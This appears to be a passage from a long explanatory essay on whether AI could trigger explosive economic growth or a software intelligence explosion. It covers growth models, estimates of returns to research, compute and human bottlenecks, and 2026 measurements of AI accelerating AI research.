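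Christiano has used the same limit to reinterpret the Industrial Revolution. *1960* (2019), an essay Scott Alexander wrote for his blog Slate Star Codex based largely on a conversation with Christiano, suggests that total output may have stayed on its old curve, but extra output began to make people richer instead of more numerous. This idea is elegant but hard to reconcile with Roodman's finding that nineteenth-century growth was faster than the earlier curve would predict.

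More output no longer reliably leads to a larger population. Machines did much of the work that additional people would once have done, but, as Slate Star Codex puts it, "tractors can't invent things." A richer society can send more of its people to university and pay more of them to do research, but the size of its population still limits how many researchers it can have.

One of Kremer's calculations makes the difference clear. He replaced the third step of his model with a more general rule, suggested by the economist Charles Jones, in which the number of new ideas depends on both population and existing technology:

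dA/dt = gp^ψ A^φ

A fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate if φ (phi) is 1, and at a falling rate if φ is less than 1. Kremer chose φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2 to fit both the ancient pattern and modern growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% in population.

With these values, growth is hyperbolic as long as technology determines population. If population grows by 1% a year regardless of technology, technological growth settles at 2% a year. If population stops growing, technological growth slowly falls towards zero. The rule for research is the same in all three cases, so the earlier acceleration came from the growing supply of inventors. If population peaks this century, as the UN expects, progress should slow unless something else supplies the researchers.

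### AI as a new supply of researchers

Slate Star Codex identifies AI as that supply of researchers. If a program can do a researcher's work, money can buy computers to run more such programs, and their discoveries create more money. The programs need only do the work of people and be cheaper to multiply, so this argument does not require Good's ultraintelligent machine or any program more intelligent than people.

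This supplies the link to machines that the 1958 remark lacked. In the old loop, better technology produced more food, which let people raise more children, some of whom became inventors. In the new one, better technology would add inventors by producing more computers, which factories can make much faster than parents can raise researchers. Past acceleration does not show that such programs are possible, but it is a reason to think that growth could speed up again if they are.

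Alexander also answered a reader who expected AI to make human researchers more productive long before it could replace them. He agreed, but doubted that this would restore hyperbolic growth. One program might double a researcher's progress, but a second would not necessarily triple it. The feedback loop behind such growth works only if more spending keeps adding useful research.

Roodman gave a simple example of a society that can invest in everything, including technology. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation it doubles all four. Twice the inputs, used twice as productively, give four times the output. Investment is now four times as large, so each stock rises by four units, from two to six, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation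 and ninefold in the second.

Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that labour and technology grow at their own pace, whatever people invest. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a Coefficient Giving report by Tom Davidson, examined what happens without that assumption. If AI lets capital replace labour very effectively, models designed to explain steady modern growth typically produce explosive growth. Davidson defines this as growth of more than 30% a year, at which the world economy would double in less than three years.

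### The conditions for an explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, works out how much automation a finite-time singularity requires. If machines did all the work of producing goods but technology still improved at a fixed rate, growth would keep speeding up without output ever becoming infinite. For output to become infinite in a finite time, machines must also speed up research.

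In a simplified version of their model, the number of human workers is constant, α is now the share of production tasks that machines do, and β (beta) is the share of research tasks. K is the stock of machines. Leaving constants and wear and tear aside, technology and the stock of machines grow at these percentage rates:

growth of A = K^β / A^(1−φ)

growth of K = A / K^(1−α)

More machines speed up research, but each advance makes the next percentage gain harder if φ is below 1. Better technology speeds up the building of machines, but each added machine brings a smaller percentage gain if α is below 1. The two processes can keep accelerating each other only if the help outweighs the drag:

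β > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

When this holds, growth reaches infinity at a finite date, even though people still do some of the work. Suppose machines do a third of production tasks and φ is 0.4, the value in Kremer's calculation. The right side is then 2/3 × 0.6, or 0.4, so automating just over 40% of research would be enough. If φ is −2, so that research gets harder much faster, the right side is 2, and research automation alone could not meet the condition because β cannot exceed 1. With the same φ, if machines did 90% of production tasks, the right side would fall to 0.3.

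Small changes in φ can therefore decide whether there is an explosion. The returns to research within AI software are a separate question. The formula also assumes that tasks can replace one another fairly easily. If they cannot, even very extensive automation may have a limited effect.

### Tasks that resist automation

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, the economy spends a growing share of its income on whatever becomes cheaper, and if it is below 1, spending shifts towards whatever stays expensive. Farming shows the second pattern. Machines made it much more productive, but people can eat only so much, so farming shrank as a share of the economy and further improvements in it now add little to total output.

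If the elasticity is one-half and machines become infinitely good at half of all tasks, all the workers move to the other half and output rises fourfold. With 90% of tasks automated it rises a hundredfold, and with 99%, ten thousandfold. These gains are huge but finite. Once the economy has made them, it can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks or find ways to automate them. If they automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, output grows exponentially at a steady rate. Aghion and his co-authors pointed out that automation over the last two centuries could have worked this way, without making growth explode.

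The same applies to research, where a single experiment that only people can do may hold up any number of programs. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends less on how many tasks AI can do than on whether there are still essential tasks that only people can do.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for signs of a singularity, which he defines as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because of computing and AI. In an example quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the workforce is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital gradually makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same.

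Once labour hardly matters, output is proportional to capital multiplied by its productivity. The growth rate of capital then rises by about 10% a year, which gives double exponential growth, as in Kurzweil's equations, but not a finite-time singularity.

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. As a singularity approaches, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. The price of capital goods should fall at an increasing rate, and the capital stock should grow relative to output. Capital's share of national income should rise towards 100%, and computers, software and similar goods should make up a growing share of the capital stock.

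According to Overcoming Bias, four of the six tests failed, and the best estimates for those four pointed in the opposite direction. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing down. The last two trends moved in the predicted direction, but slowly. According to a summary on the EA Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

The tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an economic explosion by the 2010s, but they are less reliable as a forecast for a technology that did not yet exist. Nordhaus extended trends from a period when computers could replace only a small part of human work, and the elasticity could change if machines learned to do the rest. Steady trends are also a weak guide because, in Moravec's mixed model, a singularity can follow them with little warning.

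### Economists since 2023

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments over whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. They found three main reasons to think it could. AI workers would restore the old loop in which output buys more workers, their number could rise very quickly, and automating much of the economy quickly would itself give a large temporary boost to growth. They also considered nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. Regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation worried them most. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

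*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises both their argument and Davidson's as a trivial result of "knife-edge" conditions. Once AI replaces labour, growth depends on the returns to the inputs that people can accumulate. Growth eventually slows if doubling those inputs less than doubles output, and becomes hyperbolic if it more than doubles output. The paper is right that much depends on this one number, but the knife-edge case is steady exponential growth, which needs returns of exactly 1, while any value above 1 produces explosive growth. The critics' better point is that diminishing returns are normal in economics, so anyone who predicts an explosion has to show why they would not apply.

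Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) studies the case in which AI can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, without which growth cannot continue, from work that is merely useful. In his model, as computing power becomes abundant, the economy automates all the bottlenecks, though people may keep some of the other jobs. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, so growth depends mainly on how fast people and machines can build computers and is no longer limited by human labour. Wages approach the cost of the computing that would do the same job rather than falling to zero, but labour's share of total income does shrink towards zero.

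Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect the tasks done by humans to matter for much longer. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimated from American data how automation has contributed to growth, and then modeled machines gradually taking over the production of both goods and ideas. In their model, growth accelerates slowly over the next 75 years. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Growth is limited by "weak links", the tasks still done by humans, who improve slowly. Their estimate relies on past automation, which always left people with essential work, so it would be too low if AI took over the last of those tasks much sooner than the model assumes.

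## Whether research gets harder faster than researchers improve

Jones and Tonetti expect growth to speed up only slowly, because people will keep doing some essential tasks. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow if AI systems did all the work of improving AI, and Chalmers assumed that more intelligent systems would be proportionally better at design. Neither measured how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. Progress accelerates only if the gains from better researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems.

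### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe research with an equation that they call the idea production function. Leaving out a constant, it gives the percentage growth rate of a technology:

growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology and S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them work on the same ideas. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that the same researchers produce halves each time A doubles. Kremer used this equation in a different form, with ψ for λ and φ for 1 − β.

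Growth stays steady only if effort rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each time S doubles, A then doubles λ/β times, a ratio called the returns to research effort, r. Researchers often calculate r from total effort to date instead of each year's effort, which gives the same answer when effort grows exponentially.

Now let AI supply the effort. If A is the efficiency of AI software, doubling it lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives

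growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β is the ε in the hyperbolic growth equation, and it is positive exactly when r is greater than 1. The table shows three cases in which β = 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (a million-fold) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
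| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years | no end |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 101 years | no end |

The software keeps improving itself in all three cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

If β is 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, so extra researchers would have to help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. A λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 also give an r of 1.2, but ε is then only 0.1, and the doublings take 14.9 years in total instead of 7.7. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β.

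### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares how fast various technologies improved with how many researchers worked on them. It counts researchers consistently by dividing research spending by the wages of university graduates. For almost every technology, research effort rose substantially while the improvement per researcher fell. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

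Their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) repeats the calculations with two other ways of adjusting for wages. The table gives the resulting values of β, calculated with λ set to 1, and the corresponding values of r. If λ is lower, the β that fits the data is lower in roughly the same proportion, so r hardly changes.

| Technology, United States unless noted | Period | β | r |
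|---|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of the semiconductor industry | 1975–2011 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Farming, US research | 1970–2007 | 1.5–1.6 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Farming, global research | 1980–2010 | 2.7–2.8 | 0.4 |
| The whole economy | 1930–2015 | 2.5–2.6 | 0.4 |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | 3.7–6.4 | 0.2–0.3 |

Chips have the highest r in the table, even though they are the famous example of falling research productivity. Their density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. Falling productivity means that β is above zero, but progress can still accelerate as long as β is below λ.

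These figures can also be used to correct Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, in which researchers run on the computers they design. He assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work (β = 0) and concluded that speed would become infinite after four years. With the measured β of 0.2, this would take 4.7 years. Ideas for chips have become harder to find, but much too slowly to stop such a loop, and factory delays are a more serious obstacle.

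In the economy as a whole, r is well below 1, but Kremer's values give an r of 2. The two estimates differ mostly because they use different measures of effort. Kremer used the whole population, which grew by 1% a year while technology grew by 2%. Bloom and his co-authors used research spending, which grew much faster than the population. Research spending is the relevant measure if AI systems replace researchers.

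But r differs between fields of research. An AI system that improved only maize would not start an explosion, because better maize does not produce better plant breeders. The relevant r is the one for AI software and the chips it runs on, because that technology supplies the researchers.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad disputes the assumption that self-improving systems would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate for a long time. He argues that such growth is rare, so predicting it requires strong evidence, which Good and Chalmers did not supply. He also gives three reasons to expect slower growth: ideas get harder to find, a single step that is hard to improve can slow all the others, and physical resources run out. He thinks that growth in computing power overstates growth in intelligence, because computing power has risen exponentially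 for decades while performance in tasks such as chess has risen roughly linearly.

The chip figures support Thorstad's point about harder ideas less than they seem to, since a research field can have an r of 5 even while its productivity falls sharply. His point about chess depends partly on the scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, so when a player's rating rises linearly, this ratio rises exponentially. Hutter made the same kind of change of scale to his own measure of intelligence.

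The feedback loop depends on how much research the systems do. If better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, research effort doubles even if none of them is more intelligent. Thorstad could answer that this is a speed explosion rather than the rise in intelligence that Good predicted, but enough fast research would presumably also lead to more intelligent systems, if they can be built.

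His demand for evidence is harder to answer, because an r above 1 in one industry shows only that the condition can be met. AI software may not meet it, or may not keep meeting it through many further doublings.

### Yudkowsky and the evolution of brains

Yudkowsky tried to give evidence about intelligence itself in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much further a mind improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

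Yudkowsky's main evidence was the evolution of the human brain, which is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same structure. The two lines separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent given that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years. Natural selection did not become a more effective process in that time. If improvements had become much harder to find as brains got better, evolution should have slowed down on the way to humans, and he saw no sign that it had.

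The weakness of this argument is that selection for intelligence may have become stronger. Once our ancestors had tools and language, intelligence was probably more useful to them than it had been to their predecessors. S would then have risen along with A in the equation, and we cannot tell from fossils whether brains grew because improvements were easy to find or because selection for them became stronger.

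Yudkowsky also had to explain why the huge rise in the number of scientists had not sped up progress to a similar degree. He blamed much of this on the inefficiency of large human institutions, and argued that adding people is different from improving minds. This is a fair criticism of using Bloom's figures to predict what AI would do, because the researchers in those figures became more numerous while their brains stayed much the same, and AI researchers could become both more numerous and better. For example, if research effort rose in proportion to A^1.5 instead of A, progress would accelerate whenever r exceeded two-thirds. But nobody knows the right exponent, and Yudkowsky's evidence does not provide one.

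### Estimates for AI software

In principle, r for AI software can be calculated by dividing the growth rate of the software's efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. There is a usable record of efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to train a language model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and 2026, halving about every nine months.

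Research effort is hard to measure because AI research uses both people and computers. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every 18 months over this period, and the computing they used for experiments doubled every six months. Then r is 2 if effort means people and two-thirds if it means computing. The same record of progress would support an explosion or rule it out, depending on which input produced the progress.

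Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) accept that this evidence allows an r above 1, but call it imperfect and mixed.

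In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that returns to software research could well be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI systems did all of it. They relied heavily on the Epoch estimates. Most of these measure efficiency, meaning the same result with less computing, and leave out the new abilities that software research also gives AI systems, which is a reason to adjust the estimates upwards. A reason to adjust them downwards is that the easiest improvements may already be gone by the time AI systems take over the research.

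### How fast and how far

The size of an explosion depends on more than r. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the number of computers stayed fixed. They ran the model many times, drawing the value of each unknown quantity from a plausible range. They assumed that progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32 when the systems take over, that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software can become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches its limits. The model also allows for diminishing returns when more researchers work in parallel.

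Davidson and Houlden guess that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, when both software and computing were improving, so software alone would have to produce as much progress as both did together.

These percentages depend heavily on judgement. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the range for r is 1.2, and 58% of the range lies above 1. Someone who trusted the whole-economy figures more than the software figures would choose a lower range and get fewer explosions. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

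Software can make a large jump even if r is below 1. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every nine months, and AI researchers immediately make progress eight times faster. The next doubling takes about five weeks. If r is 0.8, as in the last row of the first table, each later doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. The first year still contains nearly seven doublings, or about five years of software progress at the old rate. If r were 1.2, the same start would lead to infinitely many doublings in less than nine months, so the limits of software would have to end the process.

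Early in that first year, people might not be able to tell the two cases apart. After three doublings, the software is eight times more efficient in both, and the slower case gets there only about four weeks later. A measured speed-up in AI research is therefore weak evidence about r, since r describes how the speed changes afterwards.

### More thinking on the same computers

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which uses computers. A software explosion therefore depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, because it would multiply the thinking but not the number of computers. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how much effective research effort rises when the supply of thinking grows and computing stays fixed, in a simple model where both start out equally important.

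| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu worked out when software would improve explosively in each case. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by thinking's share of the research must exceed 1, so with a share of one-half, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, effective effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

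Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have shifted a growing share of their spending to computing. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model to figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

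In the first version, the research inputs are people and raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, thinking would be an excellent substitute for computing power, so limited computing power would not prevent an explosion. In the second version, the inputs are people and experiments nearly as large as the company's leading model, and the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

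The two results come from the same facts. A unit of computing became cheaper, but the leading models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment of nearly their size rose faster than wages. Companies also spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the price that matters is that of a unit of computing, which fell, the growing share suggests that companies were replacing people with computers. If it is the price of a near-full-size experiment, which rose, the share suggests that they had to pay for the experiments whatever they cost.

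The data are not enough to settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the periods that Whitfill and Wu list for the four companies add up to 25 company-years. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value throughout, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate has better data, but if its version of the model were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, and it made a very large difference.

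How much computing power limits research depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at one-thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, the same computers can run a thousand useful tests instead of one. Whitfill and Wu assume that this advantage stays constant. An AI researcher that became steadily better at choosing and interpreting small tests would loosen the limit. However, some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers cannot always identify them in advance by thinking more.

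### Tasks that only people can do

People can be a bottleneck too, if AI systems do most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that unlimited computing could then achieve. If L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI systems can do, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks and lies below 1. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is 18 times the human researchers' capacity if σ is 0.2, and 100,000 times if σ is 0.8. The lower limit would still allow a very large speed-up, and the higher one would hardly restrict an explosion at all. A claim that AI can do 90% of AI research therefore says little about the speed of progress unless σ is known as well.

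The limit also rises as AI systems take over more tasks, so progress might come in bursts, pausing each time the available gains run out and resuming when the systems learn another task.

### Training time

Researchers need time to turn a better idea into a better AI system. Training a large model can take months, and if every generation needs a three-month training run, generations must be at least three months apart. In the example with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, this delay would hardly matter at the start, because the doubling time reaches three months only after a thousand-fold improvement. If AI researchers began with an eightfold speed-up, and doublings took five weeks, the delay would matter immediately.

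Better software can shorten training time, unlike the factory delay in Yudkowsky's speed explosion. A company can use part of each gain in efficiency to finish training sooner and the rest to build a more capable system. With r at 1.2, each doubling should take 0.87 times as long as the last. Shortening the training run by the same factor takes about a 15% improvement in efficiency, so a twofold gain leaves a 1.74-fold gain for other purposes. This slows the explosion but does not stop it. Some improvements, such as giving an existing model better tools, also need little or no retraining.

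The schedule eventually runs into other fixed delays. Chips break, staff have to approve experiments, and a company may want to test a new system for safety before letting it design its successor. If these delays always add up to a month per generation, growth eventually becomes exponential at best, unless each generation brings a larger gain than the one before.

### Physical limits

Physics sets one limit on any intelligence explosion that runs on computers. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. Ordinary chips will reach engineering limits much sooner. In 2023, Epoch AI researchers estimated that these chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, or fewer than eight doublings. After that, computing could grow only with more electricity or a different kind of chip.

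The limit for software is harder to estimate. The human brain shows that learning can be very efficient, but nobody has shown that it is the most efficient learner possible. For their simulations, Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how far software might improve beyond the brain's level and had others review the figures. In the LessWrong comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two called these estimates especially speculative. He accepted as fair the criticism that the range was much too narrow and that a wider one would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

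The size of the limit has little effect on dates. In the example with r = 1.2, software becomes a million times more efficient after 7.2 years and 10^16 times more efficient after 7.7, so the extra ten-billion-fold improvement takes less than six months.

That calculation keeps r at 1.2 until the last moment, which is unlikely because improvements should become harder to find as the limit approaches. If r falls by the same amount with each doubling, from 1.2 at the start to zero at the limit, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Software with room for a million-fold improvement would stop accelerating after improving tenfold, and software with room for a 10^16-fold improvement would stop after improving about 460-fold. The explosion could therefore end early even if the physical limit is distant, with most of the improvement still to come, but more and more slowly.

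### An estimate from September 2026

Davidson and Houlden's r applies to a future in which AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. Cunningham works at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems.

In the basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. The strength of this feedback loop is the product of the two effects. For example, if algorithms that are 1% more efficient made systems 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability made algorithms improve 0.8% faster, the strength would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If the strength exceeds β, progress can keep accelerating without more people or computers.

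Cunningham and his co-authors measured AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from reported speed-ups among AI engineers put the gain since the arrival of coding agents (AI programs that write and run code largely by themselves) at about 9% per point, or about three-fifths of that threshold.

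This result is compatible with an r of 1.2, since the loop could pass the threshold as people do less of the work. Cunningham and colleagues say the return per point has recently been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They warn that the data and the model are very uncertain. For example, past improvements in algorithms depended on ever more computing, and a shortage of electricity or money could slow the growth of computing.

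Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it, because its strength can change as one input after another becomes scarce. The acceleration might also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. AI systems could improve much faster at the optimisation problems AI companies use to test them than at other economically valuable work. Research inside the companies would then speed up while the rest of the economy changed much less.

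## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Cunningham and his co-authors judged in September 2026 that AI was helping AI research, but too weakly for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They had to rely on what AI companies publish about themselves and on public tests of AI systems. These sources show fast progress and AI systems doing a growing share of the companies' work, but both could be true even if Good's loop had not started.

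### What would count as evidence

Showing that the loop is running requires evidence that AI progress is speeding up and that AI's contribution to research is the cause. This is difficult because AI companies have also been adding staff and computing power. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company whose inputs grow that fast could make rapid progress even if none of its researchers used AI.

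That is why Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining acceleration holds the number of people and chips constant. No AI company has tested this condition by holding both constant, so researchers have to estimate how much AI contributes to progress apart from the added people and chips.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a "reproduction number" that has to exceed 1, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. Money and chips can drive fast progress even while the number is below 1. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices, because growth is slow when the number is just above 1. If it were 1.05 and each cycle took three months, the effect of an improvement would take about three and a half years to double.

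Steady progress doesn't prove that AI contributes nothing, either. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed down without AI's help.

### Two measures of capability

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Cunningham and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up", Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In Epoch's data up to 1 September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace rose once and has stayed roughly the same since.

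AI agents probably didn't cause the rise in 2024. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues note that even then there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. An influential 2025 study found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

Ordinary growth in inputs can explain the pace since then. In Epoch's data, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points to a system's score, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms ten times as efficient would add the same. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For algorithms, they use an estimate from before coding agents were common, which puts the efficiency gain at threefold a year. Together, these gains amount to a 12- to 15-fold increase each year, which would add 16 to 18 points, slightly more than Epoch observed. Exponential growth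 in inputs can therefore produce a straight line on the index without a feedback loop.

METR measures an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the system completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's was 214 minutes. In "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In March it corrected recent values downwards by up to 20%. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

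Soon afterwards, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. If horizons began to double faster in 2026, these tasks would probably not have shown it.

### Code, spending and the work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May. *RSI Is the New AGI* puts the share before Claude Code's preview release at less than 5%. Each Anthropic engineer also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

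These figures are weak evidence of how fast research is going, because writing code is only part of it. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time on a project and AI does all of it instantly. The other 60% remains, so the project goes only 1.67 times as fast. Amdahl's law describes this kind of bottleneck, and Anthropic says it has run into one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much of the company's code that human review has become the constraint.

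A more relevant figure is the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it does the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and their ratings may be wrong about how much a person contributed.

Even if the figure is accurate, it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much more research Anthropic completed. If staff did as much as before and Claude's 26% was extra, total output rose by about a third. The best ECI score rises by about seven points in six months, so output rose by roughly 4% per point, far below Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15%. The true gain could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if people handed over work they would otherwise have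 done.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced an OpenAI chart of daily spending on coding agents by the company's median researcher, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thinks the agents are worth paying for, but higher spending doesn't necessarily produce proportionally more research.

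### AI systems doing research

Tests of research itself have given mixed results. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

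METR then had six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 to spend on computing. At the estimated human rate, that sum would buy a speed-up of about 4%. So far AI agents have made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found many of the easier improvements.

In other evaluations, AI models do better than people at some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but do poorly at complex debugging. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making research decisions. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.

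*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may quickly clear the low branches but be unable to reach the high ones. When a company first gives agents a piece of software to improve, it may therefore see a burst of progress that soon runs out. Evidence of a feedback loop would have to show that the improvements help the next agents make gains that earlier agents could not.

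Open-ended research is harder to automate. In two case studies published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they suggest that agents can run experiments before they can reliably judge what the experiments show. In September, Ramez Naam looked for signs of an intelligence explosion in OpenAI's results on real research tasks and concluded that performance on those tasks had been flat.

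Klainerman distinguishes several achievements that people call self-improvement. AlphaZero became better at chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning system that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly changes its own coding software, and some changes make it better at finding further improvements. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman expects improvements that need new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future. He asks what an optimisation process would have had to minimise to discover calculus or evolution.

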